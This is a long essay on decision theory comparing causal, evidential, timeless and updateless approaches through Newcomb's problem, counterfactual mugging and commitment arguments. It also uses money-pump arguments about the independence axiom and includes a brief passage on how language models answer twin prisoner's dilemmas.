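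In Newcomb's problem, the agent doesn't need to be confident that the extra arrow exists. If the predictor never errs, taking one box instead of two gains $999,000 on the graph with the arrow and loses $1,000 on the graph without it, so the agent should take one box if it gives the arrow a probability above 0.1%. But it needs some reason to give the arrow that much probability. An ACDT agent that has only watched other people play may have trouble finding one, because it must first learn that their results are evidence about its own situation. A TDT agent assumes from the start that the same procedure in the same situation gives the same output.

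Once an ACDT agent has learned the right causal graphs, it pays the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker and cooperates with its exact copy. It doesn't pay in counterfactual mugging, because it makes its decision only if the coin comes up tails, and by then there is no heads world for an arrow to point to. Armstrong prefers to fix this by drawing the arrows from the agent's policy instead of its act, which makes the agent more like UDT. There is no such fix for partners whose responses the agent will never see, because it can't check whether an arrow to them improves its predictions.

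I would call the basic version an imitation of TDT. It relies on evidence from repeated trials where TDT relies on the shared computation, so the two can differ the first time an agent meets a problem. You can tell what the Venus calculator will display without first watching the two calculators agree a hundred times. Armstrong points out that suitable prior beliefs about algorithms and how similar they are would speed up the learning and bring ACDT much closer to the other theories. That seems right, but those prior beliefs would contain most of what distinguishes TDT from CDT.

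### Suspecting that one is the simulation

A CDT agent can also keep its causal graph but be unsure where it is on the graph. The predictor may make her forecast by simulating the agent. To be a good guide to what the real agent will do, the simulation must be unable to tell that it is a simulation. So an agent looking at the two boxes can't be sure that it is the real one, and if it is the simulation, its choice causes the predictor to fill box B or leave it empty.

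*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) considers an agent that assigns a 50% probability to being the simulation. One-boxing gains $1,000,000 if the agent is the simulation and loses $1,000 if it is not, so on average it is better by $499,500. As with the extra arrow, a probability of about 0.1% is enough to favour one-boxing, and the agent need not change its decision theory.

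The same reasoning leads a CDT agent to pay in counterfactual mugging. Suppose Omega simulates you only if the coin comes up heads, to find out what you would do on tails. Then, however the coin lands, either the real you or the simulation hears "the coin came up tails", but not both. If you think you are equally likely to be either one, paying is worth $4,950, the same as being disposed to pay was worth before the toss.

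Most predictors don't run simulations, though. Cooper and colleagues ask whether the agent could reason as if predictors did, and prove that for a wide range of problems there are beliefs about one's location under which CDT permits the policy that was best in advance. Some of these beliefs are strange. In one example, Dorothea is playing a prisoner's dilemma with her twin Theodora, whose chance of cooperating rises with Dorothea's own along a certain curve. Theodora will choose twice, with her memory erased in between. The curve is the one we would get if, each time, Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea and followed the majority with probability 5/6. There would then be six simulations and one real Dorothea, so Dorothea should believe with probability 6/7 that she is a simulation in her sister's head. This belief is strange because all we know about Theodora is that she thinks much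 as Dorothea does.

The method fails when a tiny change in the agent's policy abruptly changes what others do. Cooper and colleagues show that in some such problems, no reasonable beliefs about one's location will make CDT permit the best policy. Their positive results show only that CDT permits the best policy, not that it always singles it out.

The method also requires the simulation to want the real agent to get the money. Cooper and colleagues' decision problems contain only one utility function, the agent's own. But suppose the agent cares only about itself and expects to vanish as soon as it has chosen if it is the simulation. One-boxing would then gain it nothing if it is the simulation and cost it $1,000 if it is real, so it would take both boxes. Similarly, two selfish copies in a prisoner's dilemma would not start cooperating just because neither knew which copy it was.

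A TDT agent cooperates with its copy even if the two wear different-coloured hats and each knows which one it is. In a footnote, Cooper and colleagues explain that an agent who may be a simulation affects either the prediction or the physical choice, depending on whether it is the simulation or the physical agent, whereas in TDT and similar theories the agent's choice affects both. So an agent who accepts the simulation argument still reasons causally, but its unusual beliefs often lead it to act as a timeless agent would.

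### Hedging between theories

In the comments on *ACDT*, one commenter thought he could more easily be convinced that a different decision theory was correct than that the world had a different causal structure. Another said that someone unsure about decision theory should one-box, because the expected payoff is higher. This approach treats uncertainty about which theory is correct like any other uncertainty and weighs what is at stake under each theory.

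Suppose Beth gives TDT a probability of *c* and CDT the rest. The predictor is right 99% of the time, and the transparent box holds *x* dollars. According to TDT, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing is worth $10,000 + *x*, so one-boxing is better by $980,000 − *x*. According to CDT, two-boxing is better by *x*. If Beth weights these differences by her confidence in each theory, she takes one box when

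*c* × ($980,000 − *x*) > (1 − *c*) × *x*, that is, when *c* × $980,000 > *x*.

With the usual $1,000 in the transparent box, Beth takes one box if *c* is above about 0.1%, so even someone who thinks TDT is almost certainly wrong should one-box. But if the transparent box holds $900,000, *c* has to be nearly 92%. A TDT agent would still take one box, for an expected $990,000 against $910,000. Beth behaves like a TDT agent only when much more money is at stake according to TDT than according to CDT, or when she hardly doubts TDT.

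It isn't obvious that Beth can put the two differences on one scale. The case for doing so is fairly good in Newcomb's problem, because both theories use the same utilities and the same formula, so a dollar of expected gain seems to mean the same thing in each. But a causal decision theorist can object that the $979,000 is simply a miscalculation, and that its size is no reason to give it weight. The comparison is even harder to interpret in counterfactual mugging. Paying has an expected value of $4,950 under UDT, while an agent who has updated on the coin counts it as a loss of $100, so a probability of about 2% in UDT would be enough to make Beth pay. But half of UDT's calculation concerns a world that she knows isn't hers, and it's unclear why somebody who doubts UDT should count a dollar there the same as a dollar here.

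A theory can also dominate the weighing because it implies large stakes. If one theory implies that Beth's choice settles what a billion similar people do, and she cares about the results for all of them, then even one-in-a-million confidence in it may outweigh CDT's recommendation. She could avoid this by acting on whichever theory she finds most probable, but then she would go on choosing causally until that theory was TDT. And if she isn't sure whether to weigh the stakes or follow the most probable theory, she needs another rule to decide between them.

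The commenter who preferred to doubt the theory would instead try several theories and keep whichever produced good outcomes. He noticed himself that a predictor might pay people for believing that 19 + 2 = 20. An agent that learned only from its payoffs would come to believe this. None of these methods can help an agent that is certain of CDT, because it gives the alternatives no weight.

### One commitment, made today

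Some people can accept what FDT recommends if they think of it as keeping a commitment. The argument has six steps:

1. Agents sometimes do better by having committed themselves in advance, for example to refusing a blackmailer who can predict them.
2. Everyone agrees, including causal decision theorists, that you should make such a commitment if you get the chance.
3. You can't foresee every situation of this kind, but a single general commitment would cover them all: from now on, do whatever it would have been good to have committed yourself to.
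4. Predictors who examine you later can respond to the commitment, so you should make it as soon as possible, which means today.
5. You can make it simply by deciding to, just as you can get yourself up early by resolving to do so the night before.
6. Somebody who has made the commitment and keeps it will do what FDT recommends.

This argument doesn't require you to say that paying the driver is rational once you have reached the city. Decision theory could study which choices are rational, and a separate field could study when to stop your later self from making those rational choices. Whether a person can keep such a commitment is a psychological question, and the problem with the argument starts earlier, at step 3.

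The phrase "whatever it would have been good to have committed yourself to" doesn't specify when the commitment would have been made or how to judge whether it was good. If a CDT agent settles both questions today, it will count only the effects of a commitment made today, and so it will adopt Son-of-CDT, which makes an exception for predictors who examined the agent before today.

We could backdate the commitment, so that the agent does whatever a CDT agent would have wanted to commit itself to before the universe began, had it existed then. An agent with this rule refuses to pay in retro blackmail, even though the researcher took its code before it adopted the rule. But a CDT agent has no causal reason to adopt the backdated rule, and the rule is not quite equivalent to TDT. Suppose two alien civilisations that have been too far apart to exchange signals since the universe began happen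 to build AIs with the same decision procedure. The AIs finally meet in a prisoner's dilemma. Neither could have caused the other to cooperate by committing itself to cooperate, however early it did so. A TDT agent would still cooperate, because the same computation produces both choices.

So the commitment supplies only part of TDT. It stops the agent from going back on a good plan, but to decide which plans are good, the agent still needs a view about what depends on its choices. Proponents of the argument accept this, and some would willingly combine the commitment with EDT.

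### Whether anyone foresaw the commitment

Proponents also argue that predictors who looked too early are not a problem for people, because nobody has ever predicted human beings closely enough. The exception in Son-of-CDT would make a difference only if somebody had modelled you before you committed, and well enough to tell whether you would adopt FDT or the version with the exception. That is hard to imagine, because the two are so similar.

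This seems right at both extremes, but the difficulty is with predictors in between. If a perfect predictor had examined you before your commitment, the exception would cost you $999,000, but there has been no such predictor. If a predictor had merely guessed from your handwriting, her guess wouldn't depend on your decision procedure, and an FDT agent would take both boxes too.

Some defenders of FDT distinguish a whole person from the fairly simple procedure she uses to make a particular decision. A predictor can tell that a person would one-box by modelling only that procedure, even with no idea what she would draw if given a pen. This works if she has already settled on FDT, but a person who is still making up her mind may be swayed by her temperament or the last argument she heard, so a predictor would have to model much more of her.

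Suppose a predictor examined Carol while she was undecided between CDT and FDT. The predictor knew that CDT agents take both boxes and had worked out that FDT agents take one. She couldn't tell which theory Carol would choose, so she put the chance of FDT at 30% and filled box B with that probability. If Carol has become an FDT agent by the time she faces the boxes, she reasons that the predictor would never have filled box B if FDT's output in this situation had been to take both. One-boxing is therefore worth $300,000 to her and two-boxing $1,000.

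But suppose Carol is still choosing which decision theory to adopt. The box has a 30% chance of being full whichever theory she picks, because the predictor knew about FDT but couldn't foresee her choice. Full FDT will bring her $300,000 on average, and FDT with an exception for this predictor will bring her $301,000. This time, she should prefer the exception whether she uses CDT or already reasons timelessly about her choice of theory, because the forecast didn't depend on that choice.

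So the exception can matter even if the predictor only understands FDT and guesses how likely a person is to adopt it, without foreseeing their commitment in detail. The sum at stake is only the usual $1,000, and few people have had their rewards fixed in this way, so the practical point behind the proponents' answer mostly holds. But an undecided person who asks what they would gain by converting may still get an answer that falls short of FDT.

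### People who were never CDT agents

The results about Son-of-CDT apply to an agent that makes every decision by CDT, including decisions about its own code. People don't do this. Many keep promises to people they will never see again, and many are inclined to take one box in Newcomb's problem. Even among professional philosophers, the 2009 PhilPapers survey found 31% in favour of taking both boxes and 21% in favour of taking one, with the remaining answers mostly from people who were undecided or didn't know the problem well. So, the argument goes, people can adopt TDT even if a pure CDT agent can't become a TDT agent.

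The argument removes an obstacle. If a pure CDT agent could somehow become a TDT agent, it would from then on refuse to pay in retro blackmail, even if the researcher had only its old code. The results show that CDT won't recommend the change, but not that the changed agent would choose badly or that nothing else could bring the change about.

A person who isn't a CDT agent still needs a reason to become a TDT agent. If she asks what she will gain from now on by changing how she chooses, she is asking a causal question, and it will lead her to the exception clause however little she reasons causally in the rest of her life. She avoids this if she asks which theory is correct. If the example of the two calculators persuades her that outputs of the same computation vary together, she has changed her mind about what depends on what, and she doesn't need to show that the change will benefit her.

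This is the only human route that can lead to TDT itself, with no exception for early predictors, but it's also the least certain to get there. A person who can be persuaded to adopt TDT can also be persuaded to adopt CDT, as presumably happened to some of the philosophers who take both boxes. Also, if a predictor examined her before she converted to TDT, the conversion benefits her only if the predictor foresaw it. A researcher who wrongly expected her to still pay would release the virus, and she would lose $150 million by refusing instead of $100 million by paying.

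### Building or training a timeless agent

An agent designed by someone else doesn't have to reach TDT by its own reasoning. Its designer can judge decision theories by their results for others. Similarly, Sjölander (2026) proposes in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* to judge a theory by how a population would fare if somebody enforced it on everyone, for example through education. A designer who strictly follows CDT would still add an exception for predictors who had examined only the designer, but one who accepts TDT can leave it out.

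Training gives much less control than writing code. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told nine language models how similar their opponent in a prisoner's dilemma was to them. Six always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected throughout, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity but stopped cooperating above that. In their written reasoning, the models increasingly used the argument that similar reasoners choose alike. But Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores that were random noise, so their cooperation can't have depended on a real link between the two choices.

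More capable models seem to lean away from CDT. According to *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues found in December 2024 that a model's tendency to one-box correlated with its general ability and its skill at decision theory. Later work uses DTBench, a test that Epoch AI describes as having 407 questions with objectively correct answers and 130 about the model's own attitudes. The attitude questions can distinguish CDT from its rivals but mostly can't distinguish EDT from FDT, so a high score doesn't show that a model reasons timelessly. Training on the relevant problems doesn't reliably push a model towards timeless choice either. After reinforcement learning in environments resembling a prisoner's dilemma between twins, Kimi K2.6 switched from the EDT answer to the CDT answer on 24 of the attitude questions, and from CDT to EDT on only 2.

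## Whether timeless choice requires expected-utility maximisation

All the calculations so far have used expected utility. To justify this, Yudkowsky and Soares borrow from Joyce a theorem that an agent whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if it had probabilities and utilities. But the case for one-boxing requires little of this. If a person accepts that a perfect predictor's forecast depends on her choice, she only has to prefer $1,000,000 to $1,000 to have a reason to take one box.

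### Three parts of a decision theory

A decision theory has to settle three things:

- *Ranking*: how to compare uncertain prospects. A prospect is a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities.
- *Dependence*: what to treat as depending on the choice, and therefore which prospect each option leads to.
- *Timing*: whether to rank the prospects before or after taking account of what one has observed.

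| Theory | Ranking | Dependence | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Expected utility | Effects of the act | After observing |
| EDT | Expected utility | Whatever the act is evidence about | After observing |
| TDT | Expected utility | Whatever depends on the output of the agent's computation | After observing, except for facts that depend on the decision |
| UDT and FDT | Expected utility | Whatever depends on the output of the agent's computation | Before observing |

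TDT differs from CDT mainly in what it counts as depending on a choice, while UDT also changes when the choice is made. Neither changes the rule for ranking prospects. We can vary these parts separately. For example, one version of CDT selects a whole policy in advance but still counts only causal effects. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) likewise treats the dispute between CDT and EDT as largely independent of whether an agent should maximise expected utility.

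We can therefore state the updateless rule without mentioning utility:

choose the policy π for which V(L(π)) is highest

Here L(π) is the prospect that results, according to the agent's prior beliefs, if its decision procedure produces policy π. V is the agent's way of ranking prospects. If V is the probability-weighted average of a utility function, the rule is UDT as published. But V can be any ranking that picks out a best policy. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher on the theory of agency, suggested something like this in an online discussion in 2022. UDT could take as input a ranking of gambles that is complete and transitive but violates independence.

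In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, one-boxing ranks highest under any V that favours more money. If the predictor sometimes errs, the best choice depends on V. An agent that looked only at the worst possible outcome would take both boxes to be sure of $1,000. Most rankings give the worst outcome less weight and favour one-boxing at 99% accuracy.

### A preference that breaks independence

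Dana cares only about money. She prefers $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but she prefers a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. Many people share these preferences. The two choices are a variant of a puzzle devised by the economist Maurice Allais.

Her preferences break independence. If we mix the certain $3,000 and the 80% chance of $4,000 each with a 75% chance of nothing, we get the 25% chance of $3,000 and the 20% chance of $4,000. So no utility function fits both choices. If the utility of nothing is 0, her first preference requires U($3,000) to be greater than 0.8 × U($4,000). Her second requires 0.2 × U($4,000) to be greater than 0.25 × U($3,000). Multiplying by 4 makes 0.8 × U($4,000) greater than U($3,000), which contradicts the first.

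Dana's ranking can still be perfectly definite. Suppose she values a chance of a single prize by multiplying the prize by a weight, and that she gives an 80% chance a weight of 0.70, a 25% chance a weight of 0.30 and a 20% chance a weight of 0.27. Certainty has a weight of 1. Then:

- $3,000 for certain is worth $3,000, and an 80% chance of $4,000 is worth $2,800
- a 25% chance of $3,000 is worth $900, and a 20% chance of $4,000 is worth $1,080

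A fee that she pays whatever happens lowers these values by the amount of the fee. Her ranking is a simple case of rank-dependent utility. *On The Independence Axiom*, an essay against the axiom, lists this theory among several that relax it. In the comments, the philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that John Quiggin, who proposed rank-dependent utility in 1982, was describing how people choose rather than how they should. But Thornley adds that the philosopher Lara Buchak defends a theory of this kind as a standard of rational choice.

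Now suppose that Dana has to win a draw before she can choose. She has a 25% chance of getting to choose between the certain $3,000 and the 80% chance of $4,000, and a 75% chance of getting nothing. Before the draw, planning to take the certain money gives her a 25% chance of $3,000, and planning to gamble gives her a 20% chance of $4,000. She prefers the plan to gamble. But if she wins the draw, she will have to choose between $3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of $4,000, and when she considers those options on their own, she prefers the $3,000.

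### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

A dealer can try to make money out of this. Dana starts with a safe ticket, which pays $3,000 if she wins the draw. Before the draw, the dealer offers to charge her $1 to swap it for a risky ticket, which gives her an 80% chance of $4,000 if she wins. If she swaps and then wins the draw, he will offer to swap the tickets back for another $1. She knows all this from the start.

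A *naive* chooser picks whichever plan looks best at the moment, without asking whether she will keep to it. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts what she will prefer later and picks the best plan that she will carry out. A *resolute* chooser picks the plan that looks best at the start and carries it out, even when she would choose differently if she were starting afresh.

| Chooser | Before the draw | If she wins the draw | What she ends up with |
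|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Swaps for $1 | Swaps back for $1 | 25% chance of $2,998; otherwise she loses $1 |
| Sophisticated | Keeps the safe ticket | Takes the $3,000 | 25% chance of $3,000; otherwise nothing |
| Resolute | Swaps for $1 | Keeps the risky ticket | 20% chance of $3,999; otherwise she loses $1 |

The naive Dana would have been better off turning down both offers, whichever way the draw went. The dealer has used her as a money pump, collecting fees for swaps that return her to her original prospect. The resolute Dana also pays $1, but she gets a prospect she prefers to the one she started with.

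The sophisticated Dana pays nothing here, but she ends up with a prospect worth $900 to her when one worth $1,079 was available, because she can't rely on herself to keep the risky ticket. The dealer can also exploit this. Suppose she starts with the risky ticket, and he plans to offer her the safe one for $1 if she wins the draw. She foresees that she will accept, so she really has a 25% chance of $2,999, worth about $900 to her. Without him, her ticket is worth $1,080, so if he offers before the draw to stay away for a fee, she will pay up to about $180. She could keep the ticket for free by turning down one later offer.

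*On The Independence Axiom* originally claimed that sophisticated choosers are immune to money pumps. It now includes a correction, added after Thornley pointed out that, on the usual definition, anyone who knowingly pays for what she could have kept for free has been money-pumped.

If Dana is resolute and starts with the risky ticket, she keeps it and pays nobody. The philosopher Edward McClennen developed this approach in a 1990 book. The updateless rule produces the same behaviour without a separate resolution. It ranks policies by the prospects they offered before the draw. Winning the draw doesn't change that ranking, so Dana gets the same answer whenever she applies the rule.

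### The premise behind the money pump

We can state the argument for independence without Dana's numbers. Suppose somebody prefers A to B, but prefers a lottery between B and C to the same lottery with A in place of B. She enters a draw in which she gets C if she loses and chooses between A and B if she wins. Before the draw, she plans to choose B. If she wins, only A and B are still possible, and she prefers A. She therefore abandons her plan, and a dealer can charge her for the change.

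In 1988, the economist Peter Hammond proved that independence follows from two conditions. The first is *dynamic consistency*, which means carrying out whatever one planned. The second is *separability*, which means that what one should choose at a given point depends only on what is still possible from there. Hammond called this second condition consequentialism, though it has little to do with the ethical theory of that name. Johan Gustafsson defends separability in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), where he calls it Decision-Tree Separability.

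The naive and sophisticated Danas both obey separability, but the naive one breaks her plans, while the sophisticated one makes only plans that she will keep. The resolute Dana is dynamically consistent and rejects separability, since she declines the $3,000 because of a 75% risk that is now over. So the money pump shows only that people who accept separability must obey independence.

Even for them, the argument may not fully establish expected utility. Independence comes in several strengths, the weakest of which forbids only reversals like Dana's. The version in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem also forbids a preference for A over B from turning into indifference after the mixing. Gustafsson argues in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* that the versions differ significantly in how much they support expected utility and in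 what assumptions are needed to defend them. Bales also points out that nobody has a money pump for continuity. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid an arbitrarily small risk, but this is not a guaranteed loss.

The economist Mark Machina argued against separability, on the grounds that risks already run can matter to what one should do now. In an example similar to his, a parent has one old car to give to one of her two children. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than simply pick one. The coin favours the older child, and the younger one asks for another toss. If the parent considered only what was still possible, she would again prefer a toss to a decision, and would have to keep tossing forever. A sensible parent would say that the younger child has had a fair chance.

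In *Why you must maximize expected utility* (2012), Benja Fallenstein thinks that the example of the parent and the car doesn't violate independence. If the parent cares about how she reached the decision, then "the older child got the car after a fair toss" and "the older child got the car because I said so" are different outcomes, and she can give them different utilities. Similarly, Thornley says that someone with Allais's preferences may be avoiding the disappointment of getting nothing after turning down a sure thing. Getting nothing and being disappointed is a worse outcome than just getting nothing, so such a person may be maximising expected utility.

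But *On The Independence Axiom* objects that if we may redescribe outcomes whenever a preference seems to break the axiom, no behaviour could ever break it. Redescription is also a problem for the money pump, as Schwarz explains in *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?* (2022). The money pump requires the same outcome to appear at different points in a decision tree. If outcomes include everything the agent cares about, they may include what she could have chosen earlier, and then the same outcome can't appear at different points. He suggests testing decision rules on an agent who cares only about money, since a rule that fails for her can't be right in general. This is why Dana cares only about money. She feels no disappointment and has no fondness for keeping to plans, so redescribing outcomes can't make her preferences satisfy independence.

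A commenter on the essay suggested a way to test whether real people are like this. The money would go to a charity, and the person choosing would never learn the outcome, so they couldn't be disappointed by it. Another commenter said he would still choose as Allais described. Thornley said he wasn't aware of any study that had run this test.

### Declining the money one prefers

When the resolute Dana turns down $3,000, she seems to be choosing something she likes less. A commenter on *On The Independence Axiom* found it odd to worry about losing money to dealers while accepting a rule that makes one pass up the better of two options.

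*Money-Pump Arguments* considers and rejects several answers a resolute chooser might give. She could admit that she is acting against her preference, but this looks irrational by her own standards. She could say that adopting the plan changed her preferences, so that she now prefers the gamble. But then she avoids the money pump by giving up her original preferences, which doesn't defend them. She could say that she can't depart from a plan once she has adopted it. But then she has bound herself, which is an option the original tree doesn't include, and if we add it, we can make it so expensive that she won't use it.

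Or she might say that she cares about sticking to her plans. Her reasons for the plan applied before the draw, and Gustafsson thinks that having adopted it gives her no further reason to follow it now. He also thinks it irrational to care for its own sake about not being money-pumped, because a lost chance to keep something for free is a sunk cost.

*On The Independence Axiom* gives a different answer to this dilemma. An agent who evaluates the whole course of events at once has a single preference that never changes, and she acts on it at every point. She seems to act against her preferences only if we assume that her real preferences are those she would have if she considered each remaining choice on its own. On this view, Dana prefers $3,000 to the gamble when nothing else was ever at stake, but she has never preferred taking the $3,000 at the end of a draw that she had a 75% chance of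 losing.

An updateless agent can better give this answer than a resolute one, because she doesn't rely on having made a plan. Suppose Dana hears about the draw only after she has won it. If she is resolute, she has no earlier plan to carry out, so she takes the $3,000. If she is updateless, she works out which policy was best according to her prior beliefs, which included the chance of losing such a draw, and gambles. Gustafsson's question about why she would care about an old plan then doesn't apply, but he could still ask why she should care about a loss that didn't happen.

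### Garrabrant's argument

In the 2022 discussion, which *On The Independence Axiom* quotes at length, Garrabrant wrote that "the concept of expected utility maximization is a mistake". Every argument for utility he knew of relied on the assumption that when you make an observation, you stop caring about the possible worlds in which it went differently. One of his examples was a passage by Yudkowsky in which an agent sees how a coin lands and then considers only the gamble that remains. But an agent that does this refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging, even though before the coin toss it would have wanted to be an agent that pays. Garrabrant concludes that reflectively stable agents, which wouldn't choose to change how they decide, are updateless and therefore reject the assumption behind the arguments for utility.

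He added that he was claiming only that a rational agent needn't have a utility function, not that it can't have one. This weaker claim is the relevant one here, and the case for it is much better. Bales mentions it in a footnote to his discussion of whether advanced AI would maximise expected utility, as a suggestion that the argument from exploitability fails under a rival to both CDT and EDT. *On Money-Pump Arguments*, an essay about Gustafsson's book, goes further and argues that updatelessness invalidates separability, on which all of the book's arguments rely, including those for the other axioms. Abandoning transitivity creates a separate difficulty, though, because an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A may have no highest-ranked policy to follow.

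UDT came partly from doubts about the independence axiom. In a comment on *On The Independence Axiom*, Dai recalls pointing out, two months before he described the theory in 2009, that the axiom fails for uncertainty about which of several possible observers one is. Others in that discussion extended the point to more general kinds of uncertainty. His description of UDT kept expected utility as the placeholder already mentioned, and he says that, as far as he knows, nobody has yet found what should replace it.

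A reader objected to Garrabrant that once you have seen the coin, you can't affect the worlds where it landed the other way, so it would be crazy to base your choice on them. Garrabrant answered that in counterfactual mugging you can affect them, since Omega's payment on heads depends on what you do on tails. He didn't claim that you can with an ordinary coin. But he said the arguments for expected utility also rely on ignoring those worlds, which is a mistake with Omega, so we should at least take seriously an agent that refuses to ignore them.

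### Does updatelessness imply independence, or contradict it?

An updateless agent can be consistent over time without accepting independence, although one reply in the discussion claimed otherwise. Dana is an example. If she uses the updateless rule with her own ranking, she plans before the draw to gamble, and she still gambles after it, so no dealer can charge her for changing her mind. Her consistency comes from when she ranks her options and doesn't require independence. By Hammond's theorem, an agent that ranks its options again after every observation does need independence to be sure that it will want to keep to its plans in every decision tree.

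A commenter on *On The Independence Axiom* made a subtler version of this point. He said that a UDT agent may seem to break independence in its individual choices but obeys the axiom when it chooses a policy, and that it has a utility function over different things from those a CDT agent cares about. This is true of UDT as published, where it is an assumption, but not of every agent that uses the updateless rule.

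It can be hard to tell from behaviour whether an agent maximises expected utility. An agent that chooses one policy for its whole existence, with one set of prior beliefs, makes only one choice, and we can usually find a utility function that fits it. If we only saw Dana gamble after the draw, we could set the utility of nothing at 0, of $3,000 at 1 and of $4,000 at 1.3. The plan to gamble then has an expected utility of 0.26, and the plan to take the certain money has 0.25. To discover that she breaks independence, we have to ask what she would do without the draw. Another participant in the 2022 discussion concluded that an agent with a single choice to make has no other choices for it to be coherent with. He didn't think this supported Garrabrant's position, because he thought any decision theory needs some principle of coherence and updatelessness alone doesn't supply one.

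The opposite reply was that counterfactual mugging shows that updateless agents violate independence. Once the coin has landed tails, refusing (N) is better than paying (P), because it saves $100. But before the toss, an even chance of P and M, where M is whatever happens on heads, is better than an even chance of N and M. This looks like the kind of reversal that independence forbids.

The example doesn't violate Independence, which applies only when both options are mixed with the *same* third option. Here M is different for each option, since someone who pays on tails gets $10,000 on heads and someone who refuses gets nothing. The person who proposed the example noticed that the value of M depends on the choice between P and N, but still counted this as a failure of the axiom. A UDT agent with an ordinary utility function pays because the expected value of paying is $4,950, while refusing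 gets nothing, and it meets all four axioms.

Paying in counterfactual mugging violates separability, because an agent that considers only what is still possible after tails will refuse. This supports the premise of Garrabrant's argument, but it doesn't show that an updateless agent has any reason to violate independence.

A defender of independence can also adopt a narrower form of separability, on which you ignore a branch that didn't happen *if your choice makes no difference to it*. Counterfactual mugging is no objection to this, because your choice on tails determines what you get on heads. The money pump requires only the narrower form, because its tree contains no predictors and Dana gets nothing if she loses the draw, whatever she would have chosen. Someone could therefore pay Omega, accept the narrower condition and still obey independence.

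Fallenstein's argument for independence seems to depend on this narrower condition. She imagines an agent that chooses once, at the outset, between complete plans for every situation, much as an updateless agent does. Omega invites you to bet on a coin toss. A correct bet on heads wins $10,000, a correct bet on tails wins $100, and a wrong bet wins $1. There is also a 3% chance that Omega will be called away and the bet won't happen. She reasons that you should say heads, because heads is better if the bet goes ahead and your answer makes no difference if it doesn't. By the same reasoning, Dana should plan to take the certain $3,000, because that plan is better if she wins the draw and makes no difference if she loses.

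This seems obviously right about the coin. But going from "better if she wins the draw" to "better overall" requires evaluating the winning branch by itself, and Dana denies that she ranks whole prospects this way. No dealer can show her that she is wrong, because she keeps to her plan. Fallenstein puts the remaining intuition well. If you want to save as many lives as possible, it seems doubtful that the better plan at 12:01 could depend on what you had a chance to choose at 11:59. People who share this intuition have a reason to maximise expected utility, but it doesn't come from timeless choice.

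There is also a practical reason to prefer expected utility. An expected-utility maximiser adds up the contributions of the different branches, so she can ignore any branch that her choice doesn't affect, because it contributes the same amount to every policy. Dana can't ignore those branches. She takes the $3,000 if she was certain to get the choice and gambles if she had only a 25% chance of getting it, so her answer changes somewhere in between, and she has to know how likely she was to get the choice before she can make it. If she judges by beliefs from long before the draw, almost any particular offer was extremely unlikely, and she must also consider everything else that could have happened to her.

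### Why the original TDT isn't enough for Dana

The original TDT updates on most observations before it ranks options. For an expected-utility maximiser, this does no harm in ordinary gambles, because the branches she has ruled out would have added the same amount to the expected utility of each option. Updating makes a difference only in cases like counterfactual mugging, where what happens in those branches depends on her choice.

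For Dana, it makes a difference in any gamble with more than one stage. Suppose she adopts TDT but keeps her way of ranking prospects. Once she has won the draw, she treats the result as fixed, because it doesn't depend on anyone's decision procedure. She then compares $3,000 with a gamble worth $2,800 to her and takes the money, although she wanted to gamble before the draw. She will therefore either pay the dealer for both swaps, as a naive chooser does, or pay him up to $180 to stay away, as a sophisticated chooser does.

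Now suppose that a perfect predictor, rather than a draw, decides whether Dana gets the choice, and offers it only if it foresees that she will gamble. Under TDT, Dana should then gamble, for the same reason that the hitchhiker should pay, because a gamble worth $2,800 is better than never getting the choice. TDT gives her a reason to keep to her plan when her decision affects whether she faces the choice, but not when that depends on dice, the weather or the stock market.

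A person whose preferences violate the independence axiom can't simply add TDT to them. She could give up those preferences and become an expected-utility maximiser, or she could commit herself to a choice before each draw and accept the drawbacks of doing so. Otherwise she needs UDT or FDT, which evaluate choices from the standpoint before the draw, and she has to keep counting losses that she now knows she has escaped.

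## Choosing policies with preferences that break the axioms

Dana always knows the odds she faces. When nobody knows the odds, as is often the case, an agent may depart from expected utility for a different reason, which is that the agent has no single set of probabilities to average with.

### Ellsberg's urn

Daniel Ellsberg described the standard example in 1961. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball, and a bet pays $90 if it names the right colour. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No assignment of probabilities fits both choices, because the first implies that black is less likely than red and the second implies that it is more likely.

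Emma makes both choices. She thinks the number of black balls, *b*, could be anything from 0 to 60, and she won't say how likely each number is. She values a bet by its lowest expected payoff across those numbers, a rule economists call maxmin expected utility.

| Bet | Expected payoff with *b* black balls | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Red | $30 | $30 |
| Black | $*b* | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $90 − *b* | $30 |
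| Black or yellow | $60 | $60 |

*Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) adds a second stage to a similar urn bet. Emma wins $90 if the ball is yellow. If it isn't, she hears "not yellow" and can then bet on red or on black. Planning to bet on black gives her "black or yellow", which is worth $60 to her, and planning to bet on red gives her "red or yellow", which is worth $30. So she plans to bet on black.

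Then she hears "not yellow". If she updates on this for each possible *b*, the chance of red is 30/(30 + *b*), which is at least a third, while the chance of black may be zero. Red is now worth $30 to her and black is worth nothing, so she wants to switch. A dealer could charge her for switching, as he charged the naive Dana.

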